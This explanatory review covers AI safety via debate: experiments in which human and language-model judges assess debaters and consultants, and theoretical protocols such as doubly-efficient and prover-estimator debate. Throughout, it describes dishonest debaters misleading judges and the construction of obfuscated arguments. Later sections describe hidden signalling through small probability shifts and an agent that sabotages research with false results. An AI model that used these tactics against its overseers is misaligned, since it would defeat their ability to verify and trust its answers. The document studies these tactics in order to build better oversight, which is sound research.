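Before the deduction for continuing the debate, a judge who assigns a 50% probability to the right answer scores −1, one who assigns 90% scores about −0.15, and one who assigns 10% scores about −3.3. This scoring rewards judges for reporting their actual confidence, and the deduction discourages them from prolonging a debate until they have read most of the story.

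Judges usually started with probabilities close to 50%. They ended up right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimate that someone who had read the story would agree with the official answers only about 92.5% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%). The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges in consultancies would on average have scored better by answering 50% and stopping immediately.

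The comparison between debate and consultancy was not perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed in between. They used partial controls to check whether these differences could explain the result.

The judges' mistakes fit the idea that an opponent helps mainly by revealing what the other side hides. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The most common problem in debates that judges got wrong was that the honest debater had not used the available evidence well (46%). In a quarter of these debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could rebut the other.

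Michael and colleagues found no such advantage for debate over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did. It also argued poorly for wrong answers, so an opponent had little deception to correct. In its consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

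### More persuasive debaters

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues did find an advantage for debate with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit. The figures below show how often judges were right.

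| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Without the story or any help, the judge had almost nothing to go on, so debate's 28-point lead over no help mainly shows that some of the evidence reached the judge. The lead over consultancy, 22 points for models and 10 for people, is a better measure of the value of having an opponent.

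Khan and colleagues also found that making debaters more persuasive made the judge more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Michael and colleagues' results suggest the same pattern. Their judges were more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, but less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants.

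In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win instead of selecting the debaters' best arguments. An earlier attempt at such training had not made judges significantly more accurate. The 2024 study used a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for the debaters and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the researchers continued the debate from each. They then compared the judge's average final confidence in that side after the first speech (r₁) and after the second (r₂), and trained the model towards the following preference:

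target probability of preferring the first speech = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

For example, if the first speech leads to a confidence of 70% and the second to 50%, the target is about 80%. The formula does not take into account which answer is right.

Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same model before its final stage of training. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not clearly change the judge's accuracy. The consultants began to repeat themselves, and their success with the original judge predicted their success with a different judge much less reliably than it did for debaters.

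### What a verified quotation does

All the studies that hid the story gave debaters a way to prove that a quotation was real. In Khan and colleagues' version, a program labels a quotation as verified if it matches the story's text exactly. The instructions tell the judge to trust only verified quotations.

Suppose the question is whether a character is guilty. A debater arguing for guilt will claim that the character confesses, whether or not he does, so the claim alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. Now suppose the debater has to quote the confession, and that something resembling one appears in 80% of stories with a guilty character and 20% of stories with an innocent one. A verified quotation has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the judge's probability of guilt from 50% to 80%. The judge still has to interpret the passage, but knows the debater didn't invent it.

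Khan and colleagues tested the effects of arguments and quotes separately with model judges. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because lying became easier. It was highest when they could quote but not argue. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because they make debates easier for people to read and closer to real use. They limit their conclusions to settings with verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a plot that supported the wrong answer, and a judge who had not read the story could not tell.

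Accurate quotations can still mislead. One debate in Arnesen and colleagues' study is about why a family is travelling together. One debater quotes a relative who looks forward to having many children and building a community, and the other quotes the grandfather on the fortune he has made. Each accuses the other of misreading the quotation, and checking the quoted words against the text cannot settle who is right. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges also occasionally believed quotations labelled as unverified, despite the instructions.

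A small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 found that letting the judge decide what to verify could make debate worse. Copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about three invented worlds whose descriptions the judge could not read. The judge could ask another model, which had the description, whether the description supported a particular statement. That model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won in 318 debates.

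| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in a sample of 39 debates.

The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without checks but wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had asked about an at least roughly true statement by the honest debater and received a "no". For example, it asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but mentioned no dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed". The smaller judge usually went wrong by confirming something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and then trusting that debater more.

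The first problem is partly a flaw in the model that did the checking, and a better model might remove it. The second seems harder to avoid, because a judge who doesn't know the subject may not know which facts matter. When debaters use quotations, they choose which facts to show the judge. They have read the text, and the opponent can object if a quotation is irrelevant.

The larger judge was right in 98% of debates with no verification, which is surprising given Khan and colleagues' warning about invented plots. These debaters may have been bad at lying, or the wording of the answers may have given the right one away. The experiment had no baseline in which the judge answered without a debate, which could have ruled out the second explanation.

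### Why the first studies found nothing

The early and later results conflict less than they seem to. In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study, all the judges had the story and both sides' extracts, but only some had the arguments. The baseline judges therefore already had the evidence that debaters would have chosen to reveal, so the study measured only what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues' test of quotations without arguments suggests that the arguments may add nothing, or even do harm.

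In the single-turn study, the extracts had a fairly small positive effect, perhaps because judges could search the story themselves. In the later studies, judges saw only the parts of the story that debaters quoted, so good extracts mattered much more.

Michael and colleagues explained their success differently. According to Arnesen and colleagues, they attributed it to longer, more flexible and more interactive debates. Later results give this explanation little support. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and model judges did best after only one or two rounds. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, although debaters can't rebut each other in a one-turn debate.

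The judges also differed. Parrish and colleagues' first study used online workers in a hurry, while Michael and colleagues used a small group who practised for months and were told the right answer after every debate. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Hiding the story seems most important, because it determines how much a judge can gain from being shown the right passage.

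### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

In all of these studies where debate beat consultancy, the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half of the time, which is the design Roger objected to.

Michael and colleagues' results show how much this matters. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, so judges were right in about 60% of those sessions. If half of the sessions were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants. For a consultant who picks the right side with probability h, and judges who behave as they did in the experiment, accuracy would be:

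88% × h + 60% × (1 − h).

The judge's accuracy with a consultant equals debate's 84% when the consultant chooses the right side about 86% of the time, so a consultant who was right more often would beat debate. Roger is right that the choice of baseline can reverse the ranking. But a judge who always agreed with such a consultant would do even better, so, as Michael replied, a high score would be little evidence of good supervision by the judge.

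A judge that defers too readily can also make consultancy look worse. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that always agreed would be right half of the time, close to the 54% accuracy in that study. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained their judge on human verdicts to make it less deferential, and added two stronger versions of consultancy.

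| Protocol | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two judgments averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without seeing each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between debate and single consultancy. The other two may not be due to rebuttals either, because the debaters and consultants were trained differently. This is a problem for the 2018 proposal, which relies on debaters refuting each other's lies. It is less of a problem for the disclosure argument, which only needs each side to reveal what the other would leave out, and two consultants can do that without reading each other's case. But judges did become more accurate as debaters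 became more skilled, and Arnesen and colleagues found no such trend in double consultancy.

Another forum post from 2026 returned to images and compared debate directly with consultancy, which the 2018 experiment had not done. The judge, a small neural network, saw 4 of each image's 36 squares. The consultant and the first debater were search programs that named whichever category they predicted the judge would favour, and the main measure was how often that category was right.

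The first judge had learned only from random squares. Its accuracy with a consultant fell as the consultant searched harder for squares that would convince it, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Its accuracy with debate stayed about the same at every level of search, and at the highest level was 5 to 23 points above its accuracy with a consultant. However, at matched levels of search, debate was never more than 3 points better than averaging the judge's guesses over every possible choice of four squares. The opposing debater seemed to protect the judge from misleading selections but add little else.

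Debate's advantage disappeared when the experimenters trained judges on the squares that debaters and consultants chose. When the judge also knew which digit the consultant had named, it classified 94.4% of handwritten digits correctly with consultancy, compared with 94.1% with the best form of debate. The judge had learned to believe the consultant unless the squares revealed a lie, so honesty was the consultant's best policy most of the time.

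This result may not carry over to text. Four random squares often show roughly what an image contains, but four random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about its plot. The debaters in the image experiment also had no arguments to offer beyond the squares. Arguments may matter more when the judge has the evidence but cannot work out what it means. Carro and colleagues cite a similar criticism, that the QuALITY experiments' use of verified quotations and privileged access to the text limits how well they can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues reproduced debate's benefits on reading comprehension but not on other kinds of task.

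## When the judge has the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning

In case C, the judge has all the trial records but cannot check the statistics used to draw a conclusion from them. Suppose the proponent calculates that the records have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the drug, while the sceptic gets 1 using the same method. At least one of them has made a mistake. The judge also accepts the method, but applying it means working through 20,000 patient histories with mathematics the judge never learned.

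This is a reasoning gap. Full disclosure would not close it, because nobody is hiding evidence. The parties don't have different standards either, because a judge who could do the calculation correctly would get the same ratio as anyone else who did.

In the reading-comprehension experiments, debaters helped mainly by showing the judge passages that the other side would have left out. In case C the judge can already look at any page of the records, so an opponent has to help by pointing to the page where the calculation goes wrong.

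### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A disputed sum shows how this can work. Eight hospitals report how many patients recovered: 12, 7, 9, 15, 4, 11, 8 and 6. The true total is 72, but Alice claims it is 75, and Bob disagrees. The judge has time to look up one figure and do a few additions. In each round, Alice must split her total into two subtotals, and Bob chooses the one he disputes.

| Round | Alice's subtotals | The judge checks that | Bob disputes |
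|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First four hospitals 43, last four 32 | 43 + 32 = 75 | The last four |
| 2 | Fifth and sixth 15, seventh and eighth 17 | 15 + 17 = 32 | The last two |
| 3 | Seventh 8, eighth 9 | 8 + 9 = 17 | The eighth |

The judge looks up the eighth hospital, finds 6 instead of 9, and rules against Alice. She could not have avoided this, because her subtotals had to add up to a false total. At least one of them was false in every round, and Bob could always choose a false one. If she had claimed 72 and given true subtotals, the judge would have found a figure that matched the records whichever subtotals Bob chose.

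The judge did three additions and looked up one figure, instead of looking up all eight figures and adding them. For 1,024 hospitals, the judge would need ten additions instead of 1,023, and for about a million hospitals, only twenty. The judge learns whether Alice's total is right, but not that the true total is 72.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers up to some limit. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single number. The judge then tests whether that number is prime.

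### What a limited judge can decide in principle

To find out how far this method extends, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions such programs can solve, a class called P. With an adviser who proposes solutions, it can also answer questions in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. For example, anyone can check a finished conference timetable for clashes.

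An opponent extends the judge's reach further. In a debate with one statement and one reply, Alice has a winning strategy if:

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts Alice's claim after reading x and y.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play by the debaters lets the judge decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time. This class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

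Irving and colleagues describe this result as an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They argue that a weak judge need not limit what a debate can settle.

The judge may also need to read very little of the debate. In a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If the calculation consists of m simple logical operations, the judge has to read at most:

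log₂(m) + 3 bits.

The logarithm is the number of bits Bob needs to identify a step. The other three bits are the step's output and its two inputs. A calculation with a million steps therefore requires about 23 bits. The paper proves that for any problem a debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a judge would need to read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This figure is better treated as an order of magnitude, because the constant of proportionality depends on the problem. If a program that judged the whole debate needed a billion operations, their bound would be 33 bits. Neither figure measures how hard those bits are to understand.

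Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob had to do the additions that the judge was avoiding in order to choose the false subtotal. A computer can easily add a million numbers, but no real debater could count the primes up to 200 bits long, which would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite.

### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of unlimited computing power caused problems in debates between people. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report tests with human debaters and judges on physics problems, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. A new rule for AI debates would let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that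 would not know which part of the argument was in dispute.

They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can efficiently locate. A dishonest debater can build one by repeating a few steps:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would claim, and that it would support the answer even if it is in fact false.
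3. Argue that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then support the subclaim in the same way.

After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many false but plausible claims that it can derive the answer from. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false.

The honest debater usually knows that the conclusion is wrong from a shortcut or an intuition built up from similar problems. That knowledge may not help them find the error in an argument with a different structure. If it doesn't, the best they can reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

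Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that nobody has factored. Quick tests show that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater could pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but cannot tell which, because a debater who could always tell would be able to factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly halving the range.

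They don't think this particular argument would fool anyone, since it looks so different from the honest one. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because the honest ones could also be long and depend on every step. They laid out two honest arguments for comparison. Each had around 30 claims before it was half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater.

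Spot checks would not help much either. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check ten at random. If one step is wrong, all ten checks still pass 99% of the time, compared with 100% if every step is right. Ten passes therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, which would raise the judge's confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.3%. The honest debater's failure to find an error would be better evidence, but only if the judge knew that this debater would have found one if there were one.

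Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can essentially verify only what the debaters could check with their own computing resources. In complexity terms, this reduces what debate can verify from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time program can check with the help of random choices. They also think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument for it that a layperson could check.

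### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to require an argument short enough for an honest opponent to check in full. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) call their protocol doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. One debater writes out every step, and the other looks for a mistake and points to it. The judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

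Obfuscation fails here because Alice has nowhere in her argument to hide the error. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factors, she would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which she could never finish.

Many steps in a real argument call for human judgement instead of calculation. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, with an instruction to leave out studies that have clear flaws in their methods. Alice might exclude a study and estimate that 75% of people would agree the flaw is clear. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study under the protocol, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

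The paper proves that the number of these human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument, provided the conclusion is not too sensitive to them. If changing the probability of each human answer by one percentage point can change the probability of the conclusion by at most K points, the number of judgments grows with K². The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

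Even a fixed number of judgments can be very large. When K is 1, the published protocol requires 192 × 150² × log 100 judgments of the disputed step, or about 20 million. Nobody chose these constants to save raters' time, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. The theorem shows how the amount of work grows, but it is a poor guide to how much work a debate would take in practice.

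The result depends on having an opponent. By a 1992 theorem, a single powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true claim in PSPACE, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this fails in general once the calculation includes questions to a black box, such as a human rater. Competition between two debaters overcomes this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for calculations of this kind.

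The 2023 protocol leaves two main problems open. It works only for conclusions that Alice can support with a complete written argument, one that people could check given enough time. An expert who relies on intuition may have no such argument. The protocol also assumes that human judgements are correct on average, and it is not clear what happens if people answer some questions wrongly.

### Making the prover find the error

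In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to breaking arguments into parts, but change who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and says how likely the possible combinations are, but he does not have to say which subclaim is false. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one the judge can check.

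Suppose that Alice presents ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her conclusion to hold. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and gives the whole set no chance at all. Alice objects that 90% is too low for one of them, and the judge checks it. If her reward is the size of the error she has exposed, with a penalty if she gets the direction wrong, her average reward is:

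0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice gains nothing on average unless she can tell which subclaim is false. An error that nobody can find helped her in the older protocol but helps Bob in this one.

The paper proves that an honest prover can win against any estimator if she can break her claim into subclaims that she can answer and that meet a stability condition. It also proves that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power wins on average. This estimator finds his probabilities by adjusting them until the prover can no longer distinguish them from the truth.

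Bob's work can be much larger than "comparable" suggests if the argument has many parts. With q subclaims at each stage, his work grows in proportion to q × 2³ᑫ. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that divide into only a few parts at a time.

Without the stability condition, Bob could defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on every part of it. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by at most ε changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε.

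For example, Alice might argue that most published studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, someone would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to end the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, overturning any one of those 50 ends the majority, so ρ is 50.

An honest prover with only an unstable argument may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and they would rather reject a true claim than accept a false one. They also think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. The prover needs only one stable argument, so training should reward her for finding one.

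The main theorem behind these guarantees defined stability incorrectly in an earlier preprint, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version still guarantees honesty only on average over many questions. It also assumes that Bob can fit his strategy to Alice's, so a Bob who has learned to beat one dishonest prover might lose to another.

### Arguments that depend on every step

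*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits while covering the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her subclaims at random to examine further.

Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of 99 papers support some conclusion. If most of the 99 don't support it, then neither do at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it. Bob doesn't know which ones those are, but if he picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her. For more complicated arguments, he calculates how likely he should be to pick each subclaim.

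If the argument has d levels, one run exposes a false claim with a probability of at least:

1/ρᵈ.

With three levels and a ρ of 4, the chance that a single run exposes a false claim is 1 in 64, so 191 runs would expose it at least 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean checking 99³ (about 970,000) subclaims. If each level were as delicate as the case with 50 of 99 papers, the chance per run would fall to 1 in 125,000.

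Each debater's best strategy here is to be honest, whatever the other does, and this is guaranteed for every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better using only individual human judgements. Even if an honest Bob helps the judge, the two together need about ρᵈ human judgements, including those Bob predicts himself.

This makes precise Barnes and Christiano's suspicion that debate can verify only arguments that are small, or robust enough to be right unless they have many flaws. If every step in a long chain of reasoning has to be right, as in a mathematical proof, ρ equals the number of steps at each level, and random sampling is no more efficient than checking every step. Doubly-efficient debate can still handle a proof that Alice can write out and Bob can read. The hard cases are arguments that are too long to write out and too sensitive to errors to sample.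 Li and colleagues think progress on these will require stronger assumptions about human judgements than that people answer one question at a time.

The protocol also requires everyone to agree in advance on how subclaims support the conclusion. If two experts disagree about whether a majority of papers is enough, their standards differ, and no amount of sampling will show who is right.

### Judges who make mistakes and debaters who have to learn

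Most of this theory treats human judgement as the definition of the right answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead assumes that a person can make mistakes while checking a single model's argument. Suppose an organiser is checking a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements. A faulty schedule may break only one of them, so the chance of catching it with one random check can be as low as 1%, and the organiser needs many checks to be confident. But each check adds a chance of rejecting a good schedule by mistake. An organiser who gets each check right 99% of the time has only about an 82% chance of completing twenty checks without a mistake.

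Breaking an argument into small steps therefore helps only if the steps become easy enough to make up for there being more of them. The paper cites experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Mistaken verdicts may do more damage during training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, criticize earlier theory for assuming that the debaters already know how the judge will decide. In their model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges and have to work out which one they face. They receive a verdict after each debate but never see the correct answer.

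Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always reliable, but on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. For example, a learner that would make ten mistakes with a reliable judge might make about fifty if the judge gives five wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the number of mistakes can stay close to the number of wrong labels over a long enough period.

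They also find cases where opposing debaters can never learn the right answers but cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A debater who wants to win has no reason to choose the arguments that would reveal most about the judge. These existence proofs show that debaters may not learn to be honest even in a game where honesty wins, but they don't show how often such cases would come up in real training.

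Lechner and colleagues also question how much of an AI system's advantage comes from computation. They doubt that any system will solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, and suggest that programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, succeed by learning regularities in nature. If so, much of what looks like a reasoning gap would be closer to case A. The judge would lack the experience behind the system's conclusion, and the system might be no better than a human expert at putting that experience into words.

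### What a correct verdict leaves uncontrolled

Even when the verdict is right, a debater can usually win in several ways and can choose between them for reasons unrelated to winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests somebody neglected its maintenance. The judge would reach the right verdict, but might also form a view about who was to blame, even though nobody had debated that question.

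Their simplest example involves no false statements. A program searches a list for a marked entry and returns the first one it finds. Three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, but an observer doesn't know which half. If the program returns an entry from the second half, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of that half containing most of the marked entries. The observer's probability for this rises from 50% to 75%, even though nobody asked the program which half contained most of them.

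Holland and colleagues then analyse the 2023 protocol, in which Alice reports a probability at every step. She could raise each report slightly to signal one thing and lower it slightly to signal another. If the change is small enough, an honest Bob does not object and her chance of winning stays almost the same. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to the number of reports and to the square of the change, until the judge has learned everything about the hidden question.

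With the constants in that protocol, each change would have to be smaller than about 0.0004, so Alice would need millions of reports to convey much. A debater who chooses between whole arguments, as in the bridge example, could probably convey far more in a few sentences. Holland and colleagues measured how much information a debate contains but did not test whether it would influence a human judge.

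They propose letting Bob object to a pattern across many reports as well as to a single report. By looking at the last 100 reports together, Bob could detect a steady change about a tenth the size of the smallest one he could detect in a single report. This gives the judge more work and stops only this way of sending a signal.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Their case depends on four claims: training has made the agent good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it stays honest during deployment, and the deployment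 can tolerate some errors.

For the claim about training to hold, the game must have the right equilibrium and the agent must have explored enough strategies to find the best ones. Lechner and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that competition always leads to enough exploration. In prover–estimator debate, developers could partly check whether training had worked by looking at the prover's average reward, which falls below a known level if the prover cannot make stable arguments whose parts it can answer.

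Obfuscated arguments matter at the step from skill to honesty. That step requires research questions with arguments that are stable or short enough to write out in full, and human judges who are right about the individual steps in those arguments. Holland and colleagues add that an agent could meet this requirement and still choose what else its answers convey.

Buhl and colleagues propose training the agent throughout deployment to keep it honest, so the company would still need reliable verdicts after release. The last claim limits the argument to settings where some false results are tolerable. An agent that is honest about 99% of its results may be safe if sabotage would require many false results, but not if one would be enough.

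## Experiments in which the judge sees everything

Debaters always have something useful to tell a judge who hasn't read the story. To test debate on case C, experimenters have to show the judge everything the debaters can see. The debaters can then help only by knowing more, or by being better at solving the problem or finding mistakes in a solution.

### One design for hidden and visible sources

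In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used the same models and the same form of debate to test judges that saw everything the debaters saw and judges that did not. They drew 128 two-choice questions from each of nine collections. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five, everyone saw the same text, such as a mathematics problem, a logic puzzle or a university-level science question. In the last, everyone also saw the same images.

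The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four are far weaker than current models. The table shows which method made the judges more accurate.

| Type of question | Debate or consultancy? | Debate or direct answering? |
|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | Debate | Debate with three judges, no gain with Gemma 7B |
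| Text visible to the judge | Debate | Debate with GPT-3.5, no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro, direct answering with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Text and images visible to the judge | Debate | No clear difference |

Debate reliably beat direct answering only when the judge could not read the article. Even with debate, those judges did worse than judges who could read it.

When the text was visible, the result depended on the judge. Kenton and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037), but the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate had little or no benefit over direct answering on these questions. The image questions are less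 informative because only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so it judged copies of itself.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of question, but the consultant again had to defend the wrong answer half of the time.

A judge that sees the whole question can still have less evidence than the debaters. A stronger model may have learned a fact about chemistry that a weaker one didn't, and a debater that mentions it is supplying evidence, as in case A. Problems in mathematics and logic are closer to case C.

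Kenton and colleagues suspect that direct answering had an unfair advantage, because developers train models more to answer questions than to judge debates. They suggest training judges for this task. Telling the judges to reason step by step made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

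### Which mistakes the judge makes

Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at the sessions in which a model happened to be arguing for the answer it would have given on its own. Debate was no more accurate than consultancy overall in these sessions. The two were about equal when the judge could see everything, and consultancy was more accurate when the article was hidden from the judge. This supports Roger's objection that assigning sides makes consultancy look worse than it would be in use.

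However, the judges made different mistakes with consultants than in debates. Consultants convinced them of wrong answers about as often as right ones. In debates, the judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

An invented example shows why this matters for training. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. One judge hears only the model and accepts 95% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Another judge hears a debate and accepts 85% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. Both judges are correct 77% of the time:

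Consultancy: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%.

Debate: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 45% = 77%.

If the verdicts are used as rewards, the first judge provides no incentive for right answers, while the second rewards right answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

### A critic who is free to agree

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to problems that the judge can see in full, using newer models. In their format, a weaker model judges a proposer's solution with help from a critic, which is a copy of the proposer and may agree with the solution.

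The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program can check the answers to both exactly.

They measured the judges by macro-F1, because the solutions were not evenly split between right and wrong. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts every solution is 70% accurate but has not identified a single wrong one. To calculate macro-F1, one first works out a score for how well the judge identifies right solutions:

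F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Here a hit is a right solution that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong solution that the judge accepts, and a miss is a right solution that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this F1 score and the matching score for identifying wrong solutions. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.82 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge who accepts 55 of the right solutions and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is also 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.64.

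The table shows how many points (hundredths) higher judges' macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
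| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

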